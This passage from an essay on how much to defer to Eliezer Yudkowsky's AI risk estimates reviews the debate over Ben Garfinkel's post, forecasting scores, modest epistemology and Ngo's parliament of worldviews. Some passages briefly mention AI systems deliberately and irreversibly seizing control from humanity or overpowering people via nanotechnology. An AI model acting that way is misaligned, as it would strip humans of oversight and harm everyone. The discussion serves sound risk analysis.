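Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", and one commenter used an analogy to explain why that is a problem. Suppose everyone considers Alice unusually moral, and you hire an investigator to find as many bad things she has done as possible, then publish the list. Readers never thought Alice was perfect. If they had expected the investigator to find ten bad deeds and he found five, they should think better of her than before. To learn anything from the list, they need to know how hard the investigator looked, how many bad deeds they would have expected from someone like Alice, and how much good she has done.

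Another commenter added that the right reaction depends on what you already believed. If you accepted Yudkowsky's arguments only when they convinced you, the list gives you no reason to trust him less. If you thought he was a unique genius and believed him even when he didn't convince you, you should trust him less. And if you assumed he was wrong about everything, you should be struck that Garfinkel had to go back fifteen years for good examples. Somebody replied that this last point holds only if Yudkowsky has made plenty of checkable predictions since then, and admitted not knowing whether he had.

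Garfinkel agrees that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits to it, but he thought it fair here because Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often points to his own successes. In later reflections, posted under his forum name bmg, he also explained that he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to understand the history of the field. Yudkowsky's record looked worse than he had expected, but he kept meeting people who thought it was exceptionally good. After "Death with Dignity" he wrote down the cases that came to mind first.

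Garfinkel wasn't looking for Yudkowsky's mistakes when he came across these cases, and they surprised him. That makes his sample somewhat better evidence than one gathered by someone hired to find mistakes. But the cases that come to mind first are usually the most shocking ones, and Garfinkel himself thought it very plausible that his sample was biased.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs LessWrong, was confident that he could write a more damaging list about any other central figure in effective altruism. Garfinkel's conclusion depends on comparing Yudkowsky with other serious thinkers about AI risk. If they all have records like his, his record is no reason to lower him to their level. Nobody in the discussion tested Habryka's claim by writing a second list.

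### Youth and the two early alarms

The two clearest misses, on nanotechnology and on the plan to build AI by about 2010, date from when Yudkowsky was around twenty. To show how little such early mistakes mean, Habryka said that as a teenager he had thought that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year, and that American surveillance would bring down the economy. Someone replied that twenty is a normal age for a third-year university student, and that effective altruists take plenty of students seriously. Habryka admitted he had mixed up the German and American school systems. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the nanotechnology essay at seventeen and only revised it later.

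Garfinkel answered that few people of that age start an organisation to act on such a fear, and Bensinger took this as a compliment to Yudkowsky. Bensinger thinks worse of a student who holds an alarming belief and does nothing about it than of one who acts. It's reasonable to admire Yudkowsky for acting, but that doesn't make his forecast any less wrong. If anything, his willingness to act shows that he meant it, which makes the error more informative about his judgement at the time.

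Habryka also gave Yudkowsky credit for disowning his early work. One commenter agreed that the predictions' age was a good reason to discount them, but didn't think Yudkowsky's disavowal was, since everybody else could disavow their failures too. Habryka replied that we would surely trust Yudkowsky less if he said he had been unlucky and would predict the same thing again on the same evidence. He's right, but then the reason to give Yudkowsky credit is whatever he learned, and disowning an essay doesn't show that he learned anything.

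It's also doubtful whether two early cases amount to a pattern. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction "at each stage of his career". Habryka objected that the only two strong examples came from the first stage. The two examples also aren't independent, since Yudkowsky aimed for AI by 2010 largely because he expected nanotechnology by then.

Bensinger accepted that nanotechnology was a second case of Yudkowsky raising the alarm, but thought that two was a small number and that both technologies were worth worrying about. He saw the missed predictions as better evidence that Yudkowsky expects technology too soon. That tendency may not have lasted, though. Bensinger suspects that in 2010 or 2014, Yudkowsky expected AI later than most effective altruists who worried about it.

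Another commenter doubted that the repetition had much to do with personality. People who believe they are preventing the end of the world usually leave that work only for another way of preventing it, so his second alarm mostly follows from his first. This would explain why Yudkowsky kept working on catastrophes, but not why he was so sure of them.

To estimate roughly how much the early cases could matter, suppose there is a one in four chance that a given thinker has a lasting bias towards predicting doom, and that a person with this bias is three times as likely as anyone else to have spent their youth warning of a nanotechnological apocalypse. Learning that the thinker did so raises the probability of bias to one in two. If youth makes the evidence much weaker, so that the ratio is only one and a half, the probability rises to one in three. Garfinkel says he doesn't find it plausible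 to give the case "basically no significance", and with numbers like these he is right, although a one in three chance of bias is well short of a demonstrated habit.

### Whether he learned from them

Bensinger replied to the third premise that Yudkowsky had written about 20,000 words on his early mistakes, in essays with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Bensinger asked which error Yudkowsky was still supposed to confess.

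Garfinkel had already discussed this writing in his post. From memory and a quick reread, he took it to be about why Yudkowsky took so long to see misaligned AI as a threat. The main fault Yudkowsky finds in his old plan to build AI is that it ignored the difficulty of alignment. But Garfinkel was looking for a passage where Yudkowsky said that he had spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone soon, that he had been wrong, and that he now forecasts the danger from AI differently as a result. He couldn't find one, though he said he might have missed it.

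The difference matters because the two lessons call for opposite corrections. The young Yudkowsky feared superintelligence far too little, and correcting that error made him more pessimistic. Someone who was too sure that disaster was close would need to become less sure. The essays could be completely honest and still not correct that overconfidence.

Habryka cited the 2021 dialogue about a "teenaged futurist" as a plain admission by Yudkowsky that he had been wrong, while granting that it was obscure. The dialogue comes closer to what Garfinkel wanted, but it mixes the admission with a poor excuse about probability distributions.

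Bensinger's better example is that Yudkowsky later wrote that he had underestimated the competence of elites in business and science. Bensinger thinks this low opinion explains much of what sounds strange in the early work, because a few newcomers might overtake a tiny field whose members are mediocre. So Yudkowsky revised one of the assumptions behind his bad forecasts, even if he didn't present the change as a lesson about forecasting.

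Habryka also made a logical objection to the third premise. Yudkowsky still believes his arguments about fast takeoff and several other disputed matters, so he would be lying if he listed them as mistakes. Garfinkel can argue that he is wrong about them, but can't fairly blame him for not admitting it. The premise therefore holds only for the early dates. Yudkowsky now mostly refuses to name years, which keeps him from repeating that error but also prevents anyone from finding out whether he would.

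### When confidence earns credit

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think his confidence should count in his favour, because a person who was sure and right did better than one who hedged. Forecasters have a standard measure of this called the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero and all others are negative, so someone who gave 99% to an event that happened scores closer to zero than someone who gave it 70%. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, the unit Christiano used to measure what Yudkowsky gained from the Mathematical Olympiad.

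| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 |
| Lead of the 99% forecaster | +0.50 | −4.91 |

The bolder forecaster gains half a bit when she is right and loses almost five when she is wrong, so one miss cancels nearly ten successes. She comes out ahead in the long run only if events of this kind happen more than about 91% of the time.

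Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast gives an idea of how many modest wins a person needs to make up for one confident miss. In 2000 he gave only a 5% chance to nanotechnology arriving outside the years 2002 to 2020. Anyone who had given that 50% would have beaten him by about 3.3 bits, more than three times what he gained on Christiano from the Olympiad. This isn't a real result, because the rival is imaginary and Yudkowsky was assuming steady progress.

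A former physicist in the discussion, who shares Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, defended confidence with a thought experiment in which most mathematicians think 5 + 5 = 10 and a large minority think it is 11. The physicist gave the most credit to the people who say 10 and call everyone else totally wrong, followed by those who humbly say 10, those who humbly say 11, and finally those who are certain of 11. On this view, you can't criticise someone for overconfidence until you have worked out who is right.

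Another commenter replied with the example of a coin toss. If someone gives heads a probability of 99.9999999% and the coin lands heads, you conclude that he was joking or reasons badly, not that he is a great forecaster, because nothing he knew could have justified that number. The physicist is right about how to score a settled question, but the score can mislead when you want to know whether to trust someone next time. For that, you need to judge whether the evidence supported his confidence, and you can learn very little about that from a single lucky result.

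Nobody can yet check Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent estimate of AI doom against an outcome. Readers have to judge whether his evidence could justify such a high number, or guess from how often his confident predictions on other subjects have been right.

### The pioneer reply

Richard Ngo agreed with much of Garfinkel's argument. He thought that many people give Yudkowsky's views too much weight, and that there is a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He still downvoted the post and called its conclusion "transparently false". He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject. Ngo wrote that breaking new ground is nothing like forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most people with cleaner records have them only because they never made big claims, largely for lack of the early insights.

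He added that the early arguments about AI look obvious in hindsight, which makes it hard to appreciate how much worse the rest of us would have been at inventing them, or how many dumb things we would have said in Yudkowsky's position. He also warned that counting public mistakes rewards people who keep quiet or report something close to the average opinion, and that anyone who then defers to them is relying on people who are themselves deferring to others.

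Garfinkel replied that Ngo had answered a different question. He accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but argued that this doesn't make his probabilities unusually reliable. By 2022, few people in the community still doubted that AI risk deserved attention. They needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%, and having invented the subject doesn't make someone especially qualified to answer that.

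Ngo's point seems like a good reason not to prefer a timid thinker with a spotless record, but it only excuses a bold thinker's mistakes. If pioneers have to be bold, we should expect them to have better ideas than other people and also to be too sure of them.

One commenter compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard. The commenter said Szilard was wrong about some things, including a prediction that the Nazis would win the war, but saw years before anyone else that there would be an atomic bomb and that it would endanger everyone. The commenter ranked Yudkowsky among the ten best people to defer to about AI, and perhaps first. The commenter guessed that in 1999 Yudkowsky gave about a 15% chance to transformative AI arriving between 2025 and 2030, while even sensible contemporaries would have said 1%. If it does arrive in those years, his forecast would score nearly four bits better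 than theirs. The guess is generous, though, because by 2001 Yudkowsky's institute expected to be finished by 2020 at the latest. The commenter still advised people to move towards Yudkowsky's credences without adopting them, and to believe "we're probably doomed" with less than 99% confidence.

Gwern Branwen put the most weight on how far other people have moved toward Yudkowsky's view. He recalled that in the 1990s Yudkowsky was almost the only person who took the danger of AI seriously. Even on the fringe mailing lists where people discussed superhuman AI, many assumed that it would automatically be friendly. Now whole organisations work on the problem, and Branwen thinks they wouldn't exist without Yudkowsky. He found it perverse to treat a slight loss of confidence among their researchers as evidence against Yudkowsky, who had convinced the field that there was a problem to research.

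Garfinkel answered with an imaginary forecaster who says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invades Ukraine, and most people raise their estimates but keep them much closer to zero than to 50%. This move towards the forecaster's view doesn't show that 50% was sensible in 2020. The forecaster may have noticed something important that others missed, and people should consider it, but they needn't conclude that the forecaster is better calibrated than those who raised their estimates. The five years have since passed without such a war. Someone who had settled on 3% would now be about one bit ahead of the forecaster on a logarithmic score.

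The analogy is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because everyone in 2020 already knew that nuclear war was possible, while he raised a danger that hardly anyone had considered. The logarithmic score can account for both points. Suppose the best possible estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%. Someone who says 50%, as Yudkowsky recalls thinking in the early 2010s, should expect to score −1. Someone who dismisses the idea and says 0.1% should expect about −2, and someone who says 99% should expect about −5.3. On these numbers, Yudkowsky's earlier estimate was better than that of the people who ignored him, but his present one is worse. If the best estimate is 95%, however, his present estimate has the highest expected score of the three. Judging how much credit he has earned from the field's movement therefore requires a view about how dangerous AI is.

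Garfinkel also argued that the first person to take seriously the idea that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best person to ask today whether it did. Similarly, the inventor of the many-worlds interpretation, if he were still alive, wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true. Garfinkel does think that pioneers deserve somewhat more deference, other things being equal, partly because they have had more time to think. But they may be attached to their theory, and they may have been early because they believed it before the evidence justified it. People who changed their minds, as Karnofsky did about AI, have also shown an openness that a pioneer has had less occasion to show.

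The worry about being early for the wrong reason is serious. If a hundred people each became convinced that a different technology would destroy the world, and one of those technologies turned out to be dangerous, the person who picked it would look like a prophet, although he reasoned no better than the others. One commenter made a similar point about Yudkowsky. Someone biased towards doom spends more time looking for ways the world could end, so it's less surprising if he finds one that everybody else overlooked. Finding it is still an achievement, but it does little to show that he lacks the bias.

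It is also unclear how much of the pioneering Yudkowsky did alone. In the 1998 exchange where Bostrom told him that an intelligent machine need not be moral, the two also discussed whether to hurry. Yudkowsky thought that after billions of years of waiting, the chance of success mattered more than a delay of some centuries. Bostrom wrote that the 150,000 people who die every day must be weighed against all the minds that might ever live, an idea he developed in a paper five years later. The commenter who found this exchange concluded that many of the big ideas in *Superintelligence* were probably Bostrom's own. The commenter who had compared Yudkowsky to Szilard also named Bostrom among the few people whose record over the last ten years was as good as Yudkowsky's.

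In his last thought experiment, Garfinkel supposes that Yudkowsky wrote everything he wrote but published none of it, and that a freak magnetic storm put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would have caused none of the good that followed, but his beliefs would be just as accurate. Garfinkel concludes that someone's effect on the world isn't by itself a reason to defer to them. This answers Branwen's point about the organisations Yudkowsky inspired, since false ideas can inspire organisations too.

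A commenter objected that publishing is a kind of prediction. Yudkowsky showed that he thought these ideas mattered by working so hard to spread them, and he deserves credit if he was right. In the world of the magnetic storm, we never learn what he thought was important. The correction seems fair but small, because it supports only his choice of subject. The commenter also thought the storm would deprive us of the evidence that many smart people had considered his opinions and agreed, but those people would have the same ideas in their heads and could still examine them.

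### Surviving a predicted extinction

Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by default, which hasn't happened. One commenter thought this shouldn't count against him, because nobody would be alive to notice if he had been right. The commenter would judge him only on whether his reasons were bad.

In reply, someone asked readers to imagine being tied up by terrorists next to a friend, Eli. Eli is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb, with an even chance of going off in any given minute. Twelve hours pass and nothing happens. Few people would believe Eli if he then said he was pretty sure there was a bomb in the light fixture too.

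The arithmetic supports them. If you had trusted Eli completely, you would have started with a 99% probability that there was a bomb. A real bomb would last ten minutes without exploding only about once in a thousand times, so after ten minutes your probability should have fallen to about 9%, and after twelve hours to practically zero. This holds even though you could never have observed the explosion, because you were much more likely to survive if Eli was wrong.

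The first commenter said "oops", but was still uneasy. Eli could never have won a bet on the bomb, since nobody would have been left to pay him. People who predict extinction can lose credibility but never gain it, so they have a reason to keep quiet even if they are right. Perhaps, the commenter wrote, anyone who shares such a belief honestly has to accept this. Another commenter was willing to insist that survival is never evidence, and got a second bomb story in reply. In that story, a factory makes real bombs one day and harmless replicas the next. On a tour, Eli drops one on its ignition button and nothing happens. Only one real bomb in a million is a dud, so anyone offered a bet should bet heavily that it is a replica day.

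The puzzle is easier to avoid in the case of nanotechnology, because survivors can still see how close the world came to disaster. If the escape had been narrow, they would find that the technology was nearly ready in 2010, or that there had been a few terrifying accidents. They find instead that nobody came close to building it.

The argument applies much less to AI. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and nobody has built one. Another year without an AI catastrophe is therefore hardly any evidence against him, though it is evidence against people who said that AI would have killed us by now.

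### What Garfinkel withdrew and what he kept

Before publishing, Garfinkel estimated a roughly 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post, and he later did. The biggest change concerned his conclusion. He still believed that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers, but he called this claim "importantly under-supported" by the post. In a second version, he would either defend the claim properly or present the post as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates".

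He also narrowed his claim about fast takeoff. He meant that in the early or mid-2000s nobody had good enough grounds to be very confident in it, because the people who expected it hadn't yet addressed many possible counterarguments. He wasn't claiming that researchers now agree it won't happen.

He stood by the charge that Yudkowsky has a "substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions". He also still thought that believing in doom does real harm if the belief is wrong, and added that somebody might one day do something drastic and destructive because of it. The potential harm was a reason to care whether Yudkowsky's estimate is right, but he didn't offer it as evidence that the estimate is wrong.

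Finally, Garfinkel argued that people should discuss the track records of influential thinkers in public. Several readers disliked this. One was surprised enough by the post to check whether it broke the forum's rules, and feared that people would stop pursuing risky ideas if a single failure could discredit everything they said afterwards. Another wanted critics to refute arguments rather than criticize the person making them. Bensinger thought Garfinkel had discussed Yudkowsky's record badly, but preferred a poor discussion to none, because many people's views depend on how good they think Yudkowsky's reasoning is.

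Later critics got very different receptions depending on where they posted. In August 2023 the blogger Omnizoid published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* on two forums within a minute or so. By May 2024 it had 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and minus 32 on LessWrong. Loyalty may well explain some of the difference, but LessWrong users don't vote down everyone who disagrees with Yudkowsky. They had given 29 points to a link to Garfinkel's post and 110 to an April 2023 post called *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. They may object more to attacks on his general reliability than to attacks on a particular argument, or they may just have thought Omnizoid's post was worse.

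## How to weigh his arguments, probabilities and worldview

Someone who has made up her mind about Yudkowsky's forecasting record still has to decide how much weight to give his opinion about AI. If she can judge his arguments herself, she may not need his opinion at all. Yudkowsky recommends judging the arguments directly, and he once gave a mathematical reason for doing so.

### Whether arguments make their author irrelevant

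In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay from the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines that Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks. Arthur thinks the first, from a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and the second, from a teenage delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes, 10% likely. Neither speaker gives reasons, so Arthur sensibly goes by who they are. But if both then present equally good, full technical cases, and the references check out, Yudkowsky thinks the geologist has a slight advantage at best.

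This is a claim about conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that you know another. Before Arthur hears any reasons, the geologist's opinion is evidence, because geologists usually have good reasons for what they believe about rocks. Once Arthur has the reasons, he learns nothing more from the opinion. In symbols:

P(claim | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the opinion. The reverse isn't true, since someone who knows only that an expert believes a claim can still learn a lot by hearing why.

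Yudkowsky added the condition that Arthur knows enough to understand the technical arguments. He also accepted that authority never becomes completely worthless. An expert is more likely to know of evidence the argument leaves out and, after decades of practice, may judge a difficult step better.

Most people who read "AGI Ruin" don't meet the condition. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that an argument has a 50% chance of being sound. If she looks for a flaw and finds none, but would miss a real one 70% of the time, her probability should rise only to about 59%. If an expert who would miss a real flaw 20% of the time has also checked the argument independently and found nothing, it should rise to about 88%. A reader who never missed a flaw would already be certain, and the expert's check would add nothing. So the screening is a matter of degree, and it is weakest for readers who often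 miss flaws, who are also the most tempted to defer.

That doesn't mean readers should defer to Yudkowsky. He wrote the argument, and an author who finds no flaw in his own argument provides much weaker evidence that it is sound than a stranger who finds none. Other experts, including Christiano, have examined it and say they found flaws. A reader who can't settle that dispute herself again has to judge how much to trust each person.

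She also can't always rely on feeling convinced. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Shah observed that many strong, coherent views contradict each other and yet all seem compelling. He mentioned "epistemic learned helplessness", Scott Alexander's name for the attitude of someone who notices that clever people can talk him into almost anything and stops treating his failure to find a flaw in an argument as a reason to believe it.

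Issa Rice suggests in a short note, *Epistemic deference*, that deferring only makes sense if you don't know the "full story", which includes the reasoning behind other people's positions as well as your own. By that standard, someone who has carefully read everything Yudkowsky wrote but nothing by his critics still has to take a good deal on trust.

### Modest epistemology

A reader who can't check everything might count her own opinion as only one among many. Philosophers often use the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident. Modest epistemology is the view that, on much harder questions too, you should give your own reasoning little extra weight against that of equally informed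 people or experts.

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, defended a strong version of epistemic modesty in 2017. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (richard_ngo, 2022), Ngo describes Lewis as recommending modesty for "virtually all" beliefs. Ngo adds that Lewis accepts its strangest consequence, that people should basically never make an important decision based on their own opinions. Lewis proposed that people keep both an inside view to argue from and an all-things-considered view to act on.

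Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He agreed with economics bloggers who thought the bank was creating too little money, which meant believing that he knew better than the bank about a policy worth trillions of dollars. He thought it more useful to ask about the bank's incentives than to ask, as a modest person would, who he was to disagree. If a company's shares are too cheap, anyone who notices can profit by buying some, so obviously mispriced shares are hard to find. But nobody can profit in the same way from noticing a central bank's mistake, and the bank's governors don't lose their own money by making it. Experts in that position can stay wrong for years, even when outsiders can see the mistake.

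Yudkowsky's point about incentives seems right, but his example is weaker than he made it sound. He wrote that Japan's real output had been falling, and that it grew by 2.3% once new leaders changed the policy. But Japan's economy had already grown in 2010 and 2012, so it's unclear how much the new policy contributed. Even if the policy worked, Yudkowsky had shown skill in choosing which of two groups of economists to defer to, rather than out-reasoning economists on his own.

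Modesty has a similar difficulty, because you need judgement to decide whose opinions to average. In a footnote to his post, Garfinkel suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view among smart people who have spent a reasonable time thinking about AI risk. He says this is better than deferring to Yudkowsky but "still far-from-optimal". Some of those people deserve more weight than others, and people who choose to study a danger may overestimate it on average. You could include AI researchers who don't study the danger, but many of them have hardly thought about it.

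Few people defer to experts on everything. The former physicist who defended Yudkowsky's certainty about quantum mechanics would say flatly that a God who listens to prayers doesn't exist. The physicist had read almost none of the theology in which intelligent people argue the opposite, and wasn't bothered by that. Many atheists would say the same. But a reader who feels entitled to overrule centuries of theologians has little basis for objecting when someone else overrules Yudkowsky.

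Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky gives people a reason to defer to Yudkowsky in particular. Lewis would count him as one expert among many, and Yudkowsky wants readers to judge for themselves when experts have gone wrong. Rice notes in *Epistemic deference* that a person can defer without being modest, by picking one authority to follow. Garfinkel worried about people who do roughly this with Yudkowsky, and neither side of the modesty debate supports this.

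### Going through the claims one at a time

"Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", Christiano's June 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", consists mostly of two numbered lists and doesn't offer an overall verdict on Yudkowsky. Christiano agrees that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity. He agrees that such systems could arrive soon, without any warning that everyone accepts, and that the world might respond badly even if it did agree on the danger. He also thinks many alignment projects don't address the main difficulties.

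Christiano's list of disagreements is longer. He accepts that people must succeed on their first attempt with an AI that could kill them all, but thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from failures with weaker systems. Yudkowsky often describes an AI that invents nanotechnology and quickly overpowers everyone. Christiano expects that by the time any AI could do this, other AIs will already have transformed research or killed us by more ordinary means. He also considers Yudkowsky too pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

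People on both sides of the argument about Garfinkel's post liked Christiano's. Ngo told readers to read it instead of Garfinkel's. He also called its list of agreements a significant testament to Yudkowsky's track record, since Ngo expected many other alignment researchers to share them. Garfinkel thought Christiano's post was more useful overall than his own, but he denied that people had to choose between them. He said non-experts do, and should, form their views partly from arguments and partly from trust.

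A reader who judges each claim separately can see where she disagrees and what to read next. Suppose she assigns a probability to each of the four claims behind MIRI's prediction, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true: 95% that AI will pass the human level, 90% that it will pursue goals, 50% that the goals will be wrong and 90% that this will be lethal. Multiplying these gives a 38% chance of doom. Raising only the third to 95% would make it 73%. Most of her disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about whether engineers can give an AI the right goals, and she could spend a month on that question instead of asking how far to trust him in general.

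Christiano dealt with Yudkowsky's confidence about physics in the same way. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, he broadly agreed with Yudkowsky about quantum mechanics but thought it was wrong to compare the many-worlds interpretation to the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Astronomers observe the solar system directly, so that claim would almost certainly hold even if physicists were completely wrong about the underlying laws, while many-worlds might not. A reader can accept this correction and still think that Yudkowsky understood the physics well.

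But this method doesn't remove the need for trust. Christiano and Yudkowsky have read each other's arguments and still disagree about several of the most important claims. One commenter asked why, if Christiano's newer arguments were as obviously invalid as Yudkowsky thought, Yudkowsky couldn't explain this in a way that convinced him. An ordinary reader who finds the exact point of disagreement may still have to guess who is right.

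### How much his probabilities change decisions

Ngo thought people should follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than almost anyone else's, while allowing for his overconfidence. He argued that on big questions, deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, and the exact credences matter much less. Shah replied that this was true for researchers, whose job is to come up with something new, but that people who have to make decisions now need the credences, such as a funder deciding whether to move nearly all the money for preventing pandemics to AI.

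Ngo didn't think many decisions were so sensitive to Yudkowsky's exact credences. If Yudkowsky's credences on his biggest claims are twice as high as they should be, so that he says 90% when he should say 45%, he has made a terrible error by a forecaster's standards. But estimates of how much good an AI grant will do are so uncertain that a factor of two should rarely reverse a decision to make the grant.

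Shah answered that the difference was often far more than a factor of two. Work to prevent a pandemic from causing human extinction doesn't help humanity survive if AI kills everyone anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work matters in only one world in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50%. Somebody who moved from the 50% estimate to the 99.99% estimate would think the same project 5,000 times less valuable.

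Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's true figure was about 95%, which would mean the work matters in one world in 20. Ngo thought 99.99% was the chance of doom "without miracles", which in Yudkowsky's usage means assuming that his claims are never too pessimistic. Ngo called it "wildly bad epistemic practice" to quote such a number. Shah admitted that he had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, but said that even 95% made a very large difference in his examples. For pandemics, the difference between 95% and 50% is a factor of ten.

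These factors assume that someone completely replaces one view with the other. They are much smaller for people who defer only partly. The table shows how much a funder should discount the value of preventing extinction by a pandemic if she averages Yudkowsky's probability of doom with a second adviser's 50%.

| Weight on Yudkowsky | Discount if he says 99.99% | Discount if he says 95% |
|---|---|---|
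| 0% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 10,000 times | 20 times |

With a weight of 50% or less, it hardly matters whether he says 95% or 99.99%. It matters a great deal to somebody who adopts his view outright. So Shah's figures are a good warning to Yudkowsky's most devoted readers, while a person who averages should worry more about the weight than about how many nines he puts on the end. (This depends on taking an ordinary average. Some forecasters average the odds on a logarithmic scale, and there an extreme opinion counts for more.)

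Shah also guessed that Yudkowsky would see less than a 1% chance that giving a newcomer a typical set of alignment papers would help them become an effective researcher, while Shah would put the chance above 50%. Another example was the imagined organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems. Shah had heard that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk of extinction by perhaps ten percentage points if he had more energy and better management skills, and that the rest of the field, fully funded, could reduce it by only 0.01 percentage points. That would make his health a thousand times more important than all other alignment work, but Shah considered it ten to a hundred times less important. Ngo found the numbers attributed to Yudkowsky wild, and doubted that he had ever claimed so much.

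### Ngo's calculation

Ngo's main objection was that Shah was deferring to Yudkowsky one question at a time. Yudkowsky thinks AI is by far the greatest danger, but Ngo inferred that he also thinks money can do very little about it. A funder who accepts only the first opinion will move her whole budget to AI, which Yudkowsky himself might consider useless. Shah replied that some expensive projects make sense on Yudkowsky's view, such as paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week properly engaging with the arguments.

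Ngo then worked through the health example in his own way. He assumed that the value of the organisation depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true. Say Yudkowsky gives them 90%, Ngo gives them 10%, and every other researcher agrees with Ngo. Someone who treats Yudkowsky as just another researcher will end up at about 0.1. Ngo would first halve Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, then give the result 30% of the weight:

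0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small change. If you take Yudkowsky's 90% without the correction, you get 0.34, still only 3.4 times as much as before.

Shah wrote that Ngo's method "seems like a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses." He compared it to choosing between two charities, one that treats children for parasitic worms and one that gives poor people cash. If you think there's a 70% chance that the supporters of deworming are right and I think it's 50%, then by Ngo's method we disagree about its value by a factor of only 1.4. But people's estimates of how much good a charity does can differ by a factor of a hundred. Ngo's method also seemed to imply that no project could be more than about ten times better than one that a critic preferred.

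Shah is right that 0.205 is only a probability, and that a funder also needs to know how much good the organisation would do if the claims were true and what else the money could buy. But if the funder holds those estimates fixed, doubling the probability roughly doubles the value. Most of the gap between Ngo's and Shah's numbers arises because Ngo was comparing two mixtures of opinion and Shah was comparing two complete opinions.

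A factor of two can still change which choice is better when both options are dangerous. Another commenter gave the example of nuclear policy, where every available strategy has critics who say it might lead to war. Suppose a drastic plan to stop AI would save humanity in 5% of the cases where AI would otherwise kill everyone, but would cause a catastrophe in 10% of the cases where things would have gone well. At a 99% chance of doom, the plan prevents disaster in about 5% of all cases and causes it in 0.1%. At 50%, it prevents disaster in 2.5% and causes it in 5%. The plan is worth trying only if the chance of doom is above about 67%. Ngo replied to the nuclear example that altruists working on alignment should look for something better to do than push on such finely balanced questions. That is fair advice for a donor with hundreds of projects to choose from, but less helpful to a legislator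 who has to vote on a particular bill.

Shah and Ngo also disagreed about whether to correct Yudkowsky's confidence at all. Shah said that if he had no expertise in AI and wanted to defer, he would be inclined to give significant weight to Yudkowsky's actual worldview. Ngo didn't address the practical problem that nobody holds the corrected version, so a reader would have to guess what a less confident Yudkowsky would recommend.

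### A parliament of worldviews

To avoid deferring one question at a time, Ngo suggested imagining a parliament. Your own worldview gets some of the votes, and you divide the rest among other people according to how much each deserves your trust. The delegates then decide together what would best achieve your goals.

If the delegates vote on each question separately, the results can contradict each other. For example, three delegates might have equal votes. The first resembles Yudkowsky as Ngo describes him, the second is an optimistic alignment researcher, and the third specialises in pandemics.

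| Delegate | Is AI the biggest danger? | Can more money reduce it? | Move the budget to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's worldview | Yes | No | No |
| Optimistic researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic specialist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every delegate is consistent, but the parliament has decided that AI is the biggest danger, that more money would reduce it, and that the money should go elsewhere. You could force the decisions to agree by making each one fit those already taken, but then the outcome would depend on the order of the votes. The budget would move to AI if these delegates voted on the two factual questions first, but not if they started with the budget.

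Averaging probabilities can go wrong in the same way, as Ngo shows with a student thinking of applying to MIT. One adviser thinks she will very likely get in and very likely regret going. Another thinks she has almost no chance of getting in but would love it there. If "very likely" means 90% and "almost no chance" means 10%, both advisers give her a 9% chance of getting in and being happy there. If she averages their answers to each question first, she gets 50% for admission and 50% for being happy there, which makes 25%, nearly three times either adviser's estimate.

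Ngo proposed that the delegates bargain instead. If they voted issue by issue, delegates for a worldview with a fifth of the votes would always lose to a united majority. In a negotiation, they could support the majority on issues they care little about in return for getting their way on a few they consider crucial. Ngo thought the delegates for Yudkowsky's worldview would get a share of what promising new researchers read, but not control of the whole pandemic budget. He admitted that how to conduct such negotiations is an unsolved and quite possibly unsolvable problem.

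Ngo developed this into a general theory less than a month later. The usual method, which he calls the epistemic approach, is to combine people's credences and then act on the result. His alternative, the policy approach, is to work out what each worldview recommends and then combine the recommendations. This avoids the MIT problem, since both advisers would tell the student not to put much effort into applying. It also prevents one worldview from dominating the decision because its advocates claim that the stakes are astronomically high. When you average expected values, a delegate with 1% of the votes can win by saying that his project is a million times more important than everybody else's, whereas in the parliament he still has only 1% of the votes.

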